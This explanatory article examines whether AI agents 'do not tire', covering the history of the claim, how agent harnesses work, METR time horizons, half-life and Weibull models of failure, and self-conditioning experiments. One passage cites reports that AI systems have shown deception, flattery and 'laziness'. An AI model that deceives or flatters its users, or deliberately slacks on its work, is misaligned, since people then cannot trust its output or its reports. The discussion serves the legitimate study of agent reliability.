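# Tireless AI labor and the decline of AI agents over long runs

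## The claim that AI can work without tiring

One of the simplest advantages that writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see in software is that it does not tire. A person works for part of the day, loses concentration and has to sleep, while a program can run at any hour as long as someone supplies the hardware and electricity. This advantage comes up in discussions of risk because it does not depend on the program being clever. Some writers argue that AI systems could become dangerous without outthinking the best humans, and they cite tirelessness along with speed and, in Holden Karnofsky's case, the number of copies that could work at once. However, researchers who test AI systems on long tasks find that success falls as the tasks get longer. Whether this is evidence against the claim that AI can work without tiring depends on what the claim means, and different writers have meant different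 things by it.

### Where the claim comes from

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages that he expected digital minds to have over biological ones, a list that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. He gave tiredness a single sentence, writing that brains tire after a few hours of work and start to decay permanently after a few decades, and that microprocessors have neither problem. The sentence appears among his five hardware advantages, shortly after a remark that neurons are less reliable than transistors. His five software advantages, such as easy copying and shared memory, do not mention fatigue. Bostrom was therefore comparing brains with chips, and a chip that works reliably for years does not guarantee that a program running on it will perform as well in the last hour of a long job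 as in the first.

An earlier survey, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012), discusses tiredness under motivation. Sotala observed that people often suffer from procrastination, boredom, mental fatigue and burnout, and that a mind that never grew bored or tired would have a clear advantage over them. An artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's, might lack boredom simply because nobody had to build it in. But a faithful brain emulation, a software copy of a particular human brain, will tire if the original does. Sotala suggested replacing the tired copy with a rested one or editing its brain state to remove the effects of fatigue. He also warned that a mind that alters its own motives may pursue its original goals less well, or may merely convince itself that it is achieving them.

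Sotala took the idea of the rested copy from Shulman (2010), *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. In Shulman's procedure, an operator saves the emulation's state at regular intervals and finds the moment when it was most productive. For each short task, the operator makes a copy from that moment, has it do the task and then deletes it at once, which frees the computer for another fresh copy. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take, say, less than an hour, because human output varies a great deal with fatigue, distraction and boredom, and stops during sleep.

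An emulation in this scheme can still tire, but the operator keeps the workforce fresh by discarding each copy before it does. This works for short jobs, but in a long one the worker has to learn things along the way, and deleting the copy deletes what it learned. Shulman proposed taking a new snapshot once the emulation had absorbed the necessary information, then dividing the rest of the job into short subtasks for copies of that snapshot. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagined an emulation economy in which such short-lived copies, which he called "spurs", are the main workforce. They cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from their tasks.

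Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a more recent version of the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He defines "powerful AI" partly by endurance: people can give it tasks that take "hours, days, or weeks", and it completes them on its own, asking for clarification where a good employee would. The definition also requires millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and more intelligence than a Nobel Prize winner has in most relevant fields. Amodei does not mention fatigue in the definition, but a system that lost track of its task after an afternoon would not meet it, however well it had worked until then. He also writes in the essay that the long-term coherence of AI systems increases as they become more capable, which implies that today's systems are less coherent over long periods than they could be.

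The claim has become a selling point in business. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* asks readers to picture digital coworkers "working 24/7" on complex projects. Vlad Tenev, CEO of the brokerage Robinhood, wants every employee to manage a team of agents that stays productive overnight, according to Entrepreneur's *Robinhood CEO Says ‘Everyone’ Should Use This Method to Work*.

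### How an AI agent does a long task

An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, acting through software tools, reading the results and deciding on its next step. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to find and fix the fault. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read code, edit files, run tests and send the finished changes to GitHub, where programmers store their work, according to Engadget's *Anthropic is rate limiting Claude Code*.

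The developer's request goes first to the harness, the software around the model. The harness supplies the tools, stores the agent's notes and controls when the model continues or starts fresh. It adds a description of the available tools to the request and sends both to the model.

The core of the model is its weights, a very large collection of numbers that are fixed during training and do not change in ordinary use. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to calculate how probable each possible next token is. It then picks one of the more probable tokens at random. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that Claude considers only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999, so that it rarely produces nonsense. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the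 calculation.

In the shop's case, the first tokens might spell out a command to search the code for the word "payment". The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness runs it, adds the list of matching files to the text and calls the model again. Later calls may open a file, change a line, or run the tests and bring back a page of error messages. After two hundred steps, the text holds the original request, the files the agent opened, its wrong guesses and its repairs. A run is the whole attempt, from its start until it ends or is restarted.

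That text cannot grow forever because the context window, the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, is limited. Long tasks often exceed it, as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes. The harness then has to drop or summarize some of the text, and Anthropic's engineers concede that it is difficult to know which tokens later steps will need. The loss matters because the model has no separate memory of the shop, only its weights, which are the same for every customer, and the text the harness supplies.

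A product can be available around the clock without involving long runs. In Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), William Hu explains that an "always-on" agent is idle most of the time. It wakes when an event occurs, such as an incoming message or a timer, completes a task, saves a record of what happened and goes idle again. Such an agent can be available for a year without ever working for more than a few minutes at a stretch, so that year would not show how well it works for a day without a break.

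### Four claims in one

"AI does not tire" can mean that the hardware can run at all hours, that use does not wear out the weights, that the system needs neither rest nor motivation, or that the quality of its work does not decline however long a run lasts. People who make the claim rarely distinguish these meanings, and the evidence for them varies widely.

Computers in data centers run through the night, but with interruptions. International Business Times Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?* cites a monitoring service that counted 45 incidents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the 90 days to late October 2026. All but one were minor, and the median incident lasted just under two hours. If every incident had lasted two hours and stopped all work, the loss would be 90 hours out of 2,160, or about 4 percent. A person with a 40-hour week is away from work 76 percent of the time. Unlike sleep,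 an outage from a single fault can stop many agents at once. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, failed for many users worldwide, and problems were also reported at the competing services Claude and Grok around the same time. A later International Business Times Australia article with the same headline describes a December morning when Codex users had trouble starting new work and resuming old work.

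How many hours an agent works depends largely on what its owner will pay, and cost can limit those hours more than outages do. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits on its subscriptions because some customers were running Claude Code without pause. In its statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, it mentioned one customer who had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*, most subscribers to the top plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of the Sonnet 4 model and 24 to 40 hours of the costlier Opus 4. Since a week has 168 hours, the Sonnet allowance covered one agent working non-stop and at least part of a second, while the Opus allowance was roughly a human working week. Those were the terms of one subscription in 2025, and prices have been falling.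 Anthropic reports that on one benchmark of long coding tasks its Opus 5.5 model cost 78 percent less per solved task than Opus 5, compared with 40 percent less on typical work.

A model's weights do not wear out, because producing a token involves reading them but never writing to them. When customers complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had declined since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of servers all load the model from the same frozen file (quoted in Willison 2024). Users made similar complaints in 2025 and 2026, and both times they had noticed a real problem. Three infrastructure bugs were responsible in 2025. One of them sent requests to the wrong type of server and, in its worst hour, affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. Anthropic added that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six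 Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that the company traced the 2026 complaints to three changes in the product, which left the weights unaffected. These are a company's accounts of its own service, and outsiders cannot inspect the files. But the principle does not depend on those accounts, because reading a fixed file does not change it, although the software around it can deteriorate.

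The agent running the online shop does not build up a need for sleep. If the harness calls the model a ten-thousandth time, the model produces another token. It doesn't need a bonus either. Its effort can still vary, but for reasons other than a need for rest, so a break would not help. Amodei lists "laziness" alongside deception and flattery among the behaviors that developers have seen in AI systems. Effort also depends partly on settings. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium because the program seemed to freeze during long reasoning, and InfoQ lists this among the three changes behind the complaints. Agents also stop early for practical reasons. Tenev told his interviewer that an agent with no way to test its work eventually gives up and hands the task back to a person.

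An agent's construction does not determine whether the quality of its work will hold up over a long run. Because the model's weights are fixed, the same text leads, in principle, to the same probabilities for the next token, but every step of a run changes the text. At step 200, the model in the shop example is continuing a far longer document than at step 1, and some of that document consists of its own mistaken guesses. It may do better than at the start, because it now has the payment code in front of it, or it may do worse. One of the Claude Code faults of 2026 shows how the quality of the work depends on the text. Anthropic had meant to clear the model's older reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing at every later turn. The weights were unaffected, but the model was working from a poorer text, and Claude came to seem "forgetful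 and repetitive", according to the company's report, which Willison (2026) quoted.

Some businesses already assume that agents' work stays good over long runs. Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* reports that Wesley ter Haar, an executive at the advertising group S4 Capital, said the company's coding agents had worked for 36 to 48 hours without making mistakes. He gave no count of the tasks or errors. His staff had also written detailed requirements beforehand, and on projects lasting several days, multiple agents divided the work and checked one another's code, so his remark describes a team with built-in checks more than a single agent working alone. A proper test would compare an agent's early and late work in the same run, on equally difficult steps, judged by someone other than the agent. It would also have to distinguish a decline in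 quality from the greater number of chances to fail in a longer job.

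## How small errors compound over a long task

An agent that is equally reliable at every step still fails more often on long tasks than on short ones, because a long task has more steps that can go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, independently of the other steps, and one wrong step ruins the whole task. It will complete about 90 percent of 10-step tasks, 37 percent of 100-step tasks, and less than 1 percent of 500-step tasks, even though it is as likely to get step 500 right as step 1. A lower success rate on longer tasks is therefore not, by itself, a sign of anything like fatigue.

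If an agent's accuracy per step stays fixed at p and it never corrects a mistake, it completes N steps with probability p^N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with p at 0.99, this probability drops below one half at 69 steps. Raising p to 0.999 moves that point to 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same probability. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that small gains in step accuracy can matter a great deal on long tasks. The paper treats these assumptions only as a starting point. In its experiments, the accuracy of language models changed during a task, and the models sometimes corrected their own mistakes.

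### Measuring the length of a task

The formula needs a count of steps, but agents divide work differently. One may write a program in a single step, while another builds it line by line. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

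Their 170 tasks came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR timed skilled professionals on the tasks in more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For each task, the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a single very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average does. They estimated the times for 21 tasks without a successful timed attempt.

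Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. The researchers fitted a curve to the successes and failures, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, whatever the value of β.

The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long the agent can keep running. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. A long series of short tasks also doesn't count as one long task. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many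 workers could divide them up.

The human times also depend on who does the work. On a few real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times better. A "two-hour task" is thus two hours of work for a capable newcomer. The human times also leave out failed attempts. Often fewer than half of the people succeeded on the longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues think their method makes such tasks look shorter than they are.

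### A half-life for AI agents

An agent that can do a day's work cannot necessarily do two days' work by carrying on. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford explained why in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used the simplest model in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Ord assumed that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task if it has not failed so far, is the same for every minute of work the task would take a human. A radioactive atom likewise has the same chance of decaying in any minute, however old it is.

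The consequences follow in a few lines. Let S(t) be the chance of completing a task of length t. To complete a task twice as long, the agent must first get through one stretch of length t, with probability S(t), and then through another. The hazard has not changed, so the second stretch has the same probability as the first, and S(2t) = S(t) × S(t). Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance for a task of any length is

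S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

and T is a half-life in the same sense as for a radioactive substance.

Solving this equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p as T × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon about a seventh and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. An agent that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks would reach 80 percent on tasks of 39 minutes, 90 percent on tasks of 18 minutes and 99 percent only on tasks of less than two minutes. For 99.9 percent, the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) gives a ratio of 1/700, or about ten seconds for this agent.

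Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which his model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the measured figure was 15. He attributed the difference to measurement noise. But other models deviated from his prediction in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues report that the 80% horizons of the models they tested were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant hazard would make them only about three times shorter.

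People deviated further from the constant-hazard model. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord wrote that a constant hazard would predict 12.5 percent at 6 hours and 6.25 percent at 12, but he miscalculated. Under a constant hazard, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so the model predicts 25 percent at 3 hours, 6.25 percent at 6 and about 0.4 percent at 12. The correction strengthens his point, because people succeeded on 12-hour tasks at least 50 times as often as the model predicts.

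### A hazard that falls as tasks get longer

Gus Hamilton tested Ord's assumption by fitting a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has a second adjustable number, the shape parameter k, which allows the hazard to change with length. In terms of the 50% horizon T, it is

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

This is Ord's original formula when k = 1. The hazard rises with task length when k is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1.

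Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model and for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard. He was persuaded because k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, he noted, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits better. The values for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and the value for people is about 0.37. The following table, calculated from the formula, shows what these values mean for workers with the same 50% horizon.

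| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the 50% horizon | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1/10 of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 10 times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Under Ord's original model, an agent has practically no hope of completing a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon. With k = 0.6 it completes about one in 16 such tasks, while a person with the same horizon completes one in five. With a horizon of 1.5 hours, the human curve gives 22 percent at 12 hours, which matches the figure that had puzzled Ord. But a lower k also means more failures on short tasks, so the person in the table fails at these more often than an agent with the same 50% horizon.

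Newer models have longer horizons, but their k has hardly changed. According to Ord, the progress came from a change in the curve's other parameter, which lowers the hazard by the same factor at every point in a task. How much this lengthens the horizon depends on k. Halving the hazard doubles the horizon at every success rate only if the hazard is constant, although *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* states this rule for curves of any shape. On a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, halving the hazard makes every horizon about 3.2 times as long, and cutting it by about a third is enough to double them. Past growth in horizons therefore corresponds to a smaller fall in the hazard than the constant-hazard model implies.

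The estimates for individual models are noisy. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a lower, more human k, because a low k produces the pattern it showed, a very long 50% horizon with an unremarkable 80% horizon. But its fitted k was similar to that of other agents. He wrote that he was puzzled and that there might be too little data on any single model.

The estimates are least certain for very short and very long tasks. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's Weibull curve, and the two nearly agree for tasks of middling length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon is about a quarter of its 50% horizon, METR's formula gives a success rate of 9 percent at ten times the 50% horizon. This is also far above the 0.1 percent that a constant hazard predicts, so the rejection of a constant hazard does not depend on choosing a Weibull curve. The choice does matter at high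 success rates, where the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does. Ord concludes that 99% horizons, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain". METR does not report them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and able people

The title of Ord's second article suggests that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. Hamilton's curve does not show this, because it is based on how each run ended, not when it went wrong. It compares ten-minute tasks with 100-minute tasks rather than the tenth minute of a run with the hundredth.

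The hazard can appear to fall even if it is constant within every task, provided some tasks are easier than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. At a length of 1.5 hours, it completes 88 percent of the easy tasks and 12.5 percent of the hard ones, so its 50% horizon for the whole set is 1.5 hours. At 15 hours, it completes 27 percent of the easy tasks and practically none of the hard ones, an average of 14 percent. A Weibull curve through these two points has a k of about 0.46. The hazard appears to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy group, although the agent never becomes more reliable as it works. Ord described this effect in a footnote to his first essay, before Hamilton's analysis.

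METR's results suggest that its tasks are a mixture of some that a model can reliably do and some that it can't. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had varying results on the rest. If every task had been a coin toss, six attempts, the number METR now makes per task, would all have had the same result on only 3 percent of tasks. Accumulated random slips are therefore unlikely to explain the tasks that GPT-5 always failed. More plausibly, it lacked some skill that those tasks required, and would have lacked it however long it had been working.

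Researchers disagree about how much this spread in difficulty affects the numbers. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes the data with a model from educational testing that gives each task its own difficulty. For a randomly chosen task, it puts the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. In the discussion below the article, a METR researcher replied that METR's curve already reflects the spread, because the fit uses every task of a given length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent AI models. He suspected that errors in the human times had shown up as differences in difficulty in the article's model, since METR had timed people on only about five of its 30 longest tasks. Such errors can also lower k. If some one-hour tasks are labeled as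 three hours and some three-hour tasks as one, the success rates at the two labels move closer together, which flattens the curve.

The comparison with people has further weaknesses. Each AI model has its own curve, but the human curve combines people of different ability. Able people supply most of the successes on long tasks, just as easy tasks do in the example above, so the combined curve falls slowly even if each person has a constant hazard. Pay also affected the result. METR's contractors earned bonuses for success and speed, which Kwa and colleagues explain made it worthwhile to guess quickly or give up and move on to a more promising task. They consider the human horizon of about 1.5 hours artificially low and not directly comparable with AI horizons. Someone who abandons a 20-minute task for a more profitable one lowers the human success rate on short tasks, which also flattens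 the curve. The gap between 0.37 and 0.6 may reflect a real human advantage, such as being better at noticing and undoing mistakes, but METR's data are not enough to separate that from the effects of pay and of combining different people.

### Errors that agents repair and errors that cluster

A single wrong step often does not ruin a task, though the p^N formula assumes that it does. A coding agent that breaks a test can, like a human programmer, see the failure and undo the change. Wang and colleagues show how much such repairs matter with a small model in which a run is on track, off track or permanently lost. At each step, a run that is on track has a 3 percent chance of going off track, and one that is off track has a 5 percent chance of being lost. If the agent never repairs an error, only about 10 percent of runs have not been lost after 100 steps. If it has a 25 percent chance per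 step of getting back on track, the figure is about 60 percent. While on track, the agent makes errors equally often in both cases, but with repair only about one error in six ends the run. The numbers are invented, but they show why accuracy per step is a poor guide to success on long tasks, which depends on how often errors go unrepaired.

METR's tasks leave room for such repairs, since very few of them penalize a single mistake. Models have also become better at correcting their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the agent kept repeating an action that did not work. In 32 failed runs by o1, a later OpenAI model, they found only two such cases. The o1 failures came from harder tasks, so the two sets are not strictly comparable.

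Agents still often fail to correct errors even when they have the information they need. Wang and colleagues used Claude to trace the causes of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The fault that led to failure typically entered early, at a median of 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes in runs that succeed. The median is also early partly because the researchers looked for the earliest fault that contributed to each failure.

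The formula p^N also assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in certain runs, an agent can do much better on long tasks than the formula predicts. With independent errors, an agent that gets 90 percent of steps right would complete 12 percent of its 20-step runs without error. But it would have the same average accuracy if it made no errors in 80 percent of its runs and got only half the steps right in the others.

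Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, found that models completed long chains of subtasks more often than their success rates on single subtasks predicted. They tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks in simulated business software, where an agent might have to renew an expired login before it can fetch a measurement. They first measured how often each model passed each subtask on its own. Multiplying those rates together predicted a success rate of 41.4 percent on chains of 20, but the models achieved 74.4 percent. For chains of two, the prediction was almost exactly right.

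Part of the gap comes from how the benchmark works. The grader checks only the last subtask of a chain and the earlier ones its result depends on, so an agent can pass without getting all 20 right. Successful runs on these chains typically needed only 14 tool calls. The comparison also leaves out chains that no model passed, and including them lowers the observed success rate to 60.9 percent. Wan and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that a model that copes with the early parts of a simulated system tends to cope with the later parts too. The failures were unevenly spread. In 77 percent of the failed runs on the remaining chains, the agent did everything correctly in the software but reported the result wrongly, and nearly all of these runs came from two of the simulated systems.

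Based on 23,392 runs by ten models, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) comes to the opposite conclusion. One of the models, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8 percent of short tasks. If errors were independent, it would have succeeded on 33 percent of tasks about four times as long (0.758 to the fourth power), but it succeeded on only 22 percent. The paper's explanation is that an agent tends to persist in a wrong turn. However, the averages for all ten models do not fit this explanation well. Success fell from 76 percent on short tasks to 51 percent on long ones, then rose slightly to 52 percent on very long ones. The same calculation using the average for short tasks gives about 34 percent for long ones. This check is rough because it treats ten different models as one, but on average they seem to have done better on long tasks than they would have if errors were independent.

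In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". They cite coding agents whose runs show signs of trouble before they fail, and others whose failures cluster at a particular stage of the work. In a simulated business they also cite, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. From this they conclude that long runs tend to end either well or in disaster. If that is right, a smooth curve of success rates can be misleading, because it averages over runs that do not decline smoothly. The evidence for this split is thin, since it comes largely from that one simulation. The survey also lists the early signs of trouble among the cases in which agents do worse than the p^N predicted by independent errors.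 These signs show that the risk of failure varies during a run, but not that the overall success rate is lower than p^N. Chen and colleagues found no general theory that explains all these results.

Wang and colleagues calculate the chance of completing a long task without assuming that errors at different steps are independent. The chance of getting through N steps is the product of the chances of not failing at each step, given no earlier failure. How those chances change within a run is still an open question, and it can't be answered from success rates for whole tasks.

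*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents on its long tasks got 58 percent of steps right in the first third of a run and 44 percent in the last third, which it interpreted as a rising hazard. A rising hazard would be compatible with Hamilton's k below 1, since agents could become less reliable during each run while a mixture of easy and hard tasks still produced a flat curve across tasks. But a hazard rate counts only runs that have not yet failed, and these averages also include runs that had already gone wrong. The paper found that the first error tended to come about a third of the way through a run and that agents rarely recovered from it. Average accuracy would therefore fall during a run even if agents that were still on track remained as accurate as they were at the start. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, an experimenter has to give a model the same step twice,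 once after correct work and once after work that contains mistakes.

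## How an agent's own mistakes lower its later accuracy

An early mistake can lower an agent's later accuracy because later steps build on the wrong result, or because the agent becomes more likely to make new mistakes. If a bookkeeper gets one addition wrong on line 10 of a ledger, every later balance will be wrong even if every later addition is right. An auditor who compares each balance with the true one will conclude that the bookkeeper's accuracy collapsed after line 10. To find out whether the bookkeeper became more careless, the auditor has to check whether each balance follows from the one above it, which in this case would turn up a single error.

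Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested how an error in a model's earlier answers affects its later ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through ledgers of 400 records and numbered each record as it went. It never miscounted in 20 ledgers. Serval then ran another experiment, altering one of the model's own answers around step 100 so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number and was still exactly 10 too high up to 20 steps later. It added one correctly each time, so comparing each of these later counts with the one before would have revealed no error. When Serval stated the true count before each new record, the model returned to it within one or two steps.

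If a model's accuracy really declines, it makes new errors at a rising rate. To detect this, a researcher has to judge each step against the information the model had when the step began. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* did this, and also compared accuracy at the same step when the earlier work was correct and when it contained errors.

### A task that needs no planning

The researchers gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between -99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and gave the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth -31, the first two answers are 88 and 57. Every turn requires the same kind of sum. The list provides all the necessary knowledge and the incoming words provide the plan, so the model only has to carry it out.

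They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95 percent per step would produce that result without any decline, so the researchers also used the second auditor's rule. They counted a step as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. Accuracy fell over the turns by this measure too.

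The models were almost perfect at each half of the step by itself, looking up numbers or adding two given numbers, however long they continued. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to add a given number to their own last total, and faster when they also had to look up the number.

### Planting errors in the history

By turn 100, the model's context is longer than at the start and contains the model's earlier mistakes. To find out which lowers accuracy, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, any loss since turn 1 must come from length. Any further loss as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors, since the length has not changed.

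Both effects appeared. The researchers named the second one self-conditioning, which means that a model tends to make more errors when its context already contains its own errors. Larger models overcame the effect of length but not that of errors. With an error-free history, the biggest models in the test, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy still dropped steadily as the researchers planted more errors.

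The paper's tentative explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of wrong totals is another wrong total. The same tendency is useful when a user puts a few worked examples in a prompt for the model to follow. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a similar effect in agents built on small models, which repeat a tool call that has just failed. It connects this with an earlier finding that the more often a sentence appears in a model's context, the more likely the model is to produce it again.

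Removing a model's earlier answers from the history can raise its accuracy, the opposite of what happens when errors are planted there. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used math problems that a user reveals piece by piece over several turns, a format in which models do much worse than when they see the whole problem at once. Removing the model's own earlier replies from the conversation partly restored accuracy. In some of the recovered cases, the model's premature attempts at an answer had confused it.

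Mistakes made by others can also lower a model's accuracy. In the planted histories, the researchers wrote the wrong answers and placed them where the model's answers belonged. *Pigeonholing* (2026) also considers mistakes that come from users, such as an unnoticed bug in code they want extended. It reports that mistakes in the context reduced the performance of GPT 4.1, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38 percent in math and 40 percent in coding. Some of that loss may have a simpler cause than self-conditioning, because a faulty proof misleads a reader about the problem itself, unlike a wrong total from 50 turns ago, which has no bearing on how to add.

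How much self-conditioning matters in an ordinary run depends on how many errors the model makes to begin with. Serval's model saw its own real answers throughout, but it made errors on fewer than one in 100 steps when copying a code and adding two numbers, so its history stayed almost free of errors. Its error rate on copying and adding was about the same throughout the 400 steps, although the data do not rule out a moderate rise. It got worse at recognizing records it had seen before, but that task became harder, with more records to remember and longer gaps between the first appearance and the repeat. For gaps of 5 and 40 steps, which occurred throughout the run, it missed no more repeats late in the run than early.

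### What explicit reasoning changes

Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models when the researchers turned on "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Training thinking models with rewards for correct results may weaken their habit of continuing a pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn more independently. The model's written reasoning did not refer to its earlier answers.

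Other ways of making a model reason worked less well. Gemma3 models that were only told to think step by step remained vulnerable to planted errors. Telling models to check the previous total before each new step helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context window sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from these checks and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing them. A Gemma3 model without thinking did better when its context held only the last few turns. This is possible with a running total because the last answer contains everything the next step needs, but many real tasks depend on much earlier events.

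Thinking may not protect models in every kind of task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the thinking models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, was among the models whose performance fell in *Pigeonholing*. The test that combined thinking with planted errors covered only the Qwen3 family.

The researchers also tested the leading models of mid-2025 on a version of the task in which all the words arrive in one turn, and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These numbers count additions within a single answer, so GPT-5 might still decline before 2,176 turns as an agent. The task is also artificial, since an agent with a calculator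 would not need to do the additions itself. The researchers consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long work.

### Self-conditioning in realistic tasks

To see whether the effect occurs outside their experiment, the researchers examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks that another team had annotated. GAIA asks questions that require web searches and other tools, ALFWorld consists of household chores in a text simulation, and WebShop is a simulated online store. The researchers looked for annotations that described an agent repeating its earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that roughly 20 percent of the failures in GAIA, 48 percent in ALFWorld and 33 percent in WebShop resemble self-conditioning. They caution that judging whether a step is correct is subjective in these tasks, which is why they built an artificial one. An agent may also repeat mistakes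 because it lacks the skill to do anything better, and nobody tested this by giving these agents a history without mistakes.

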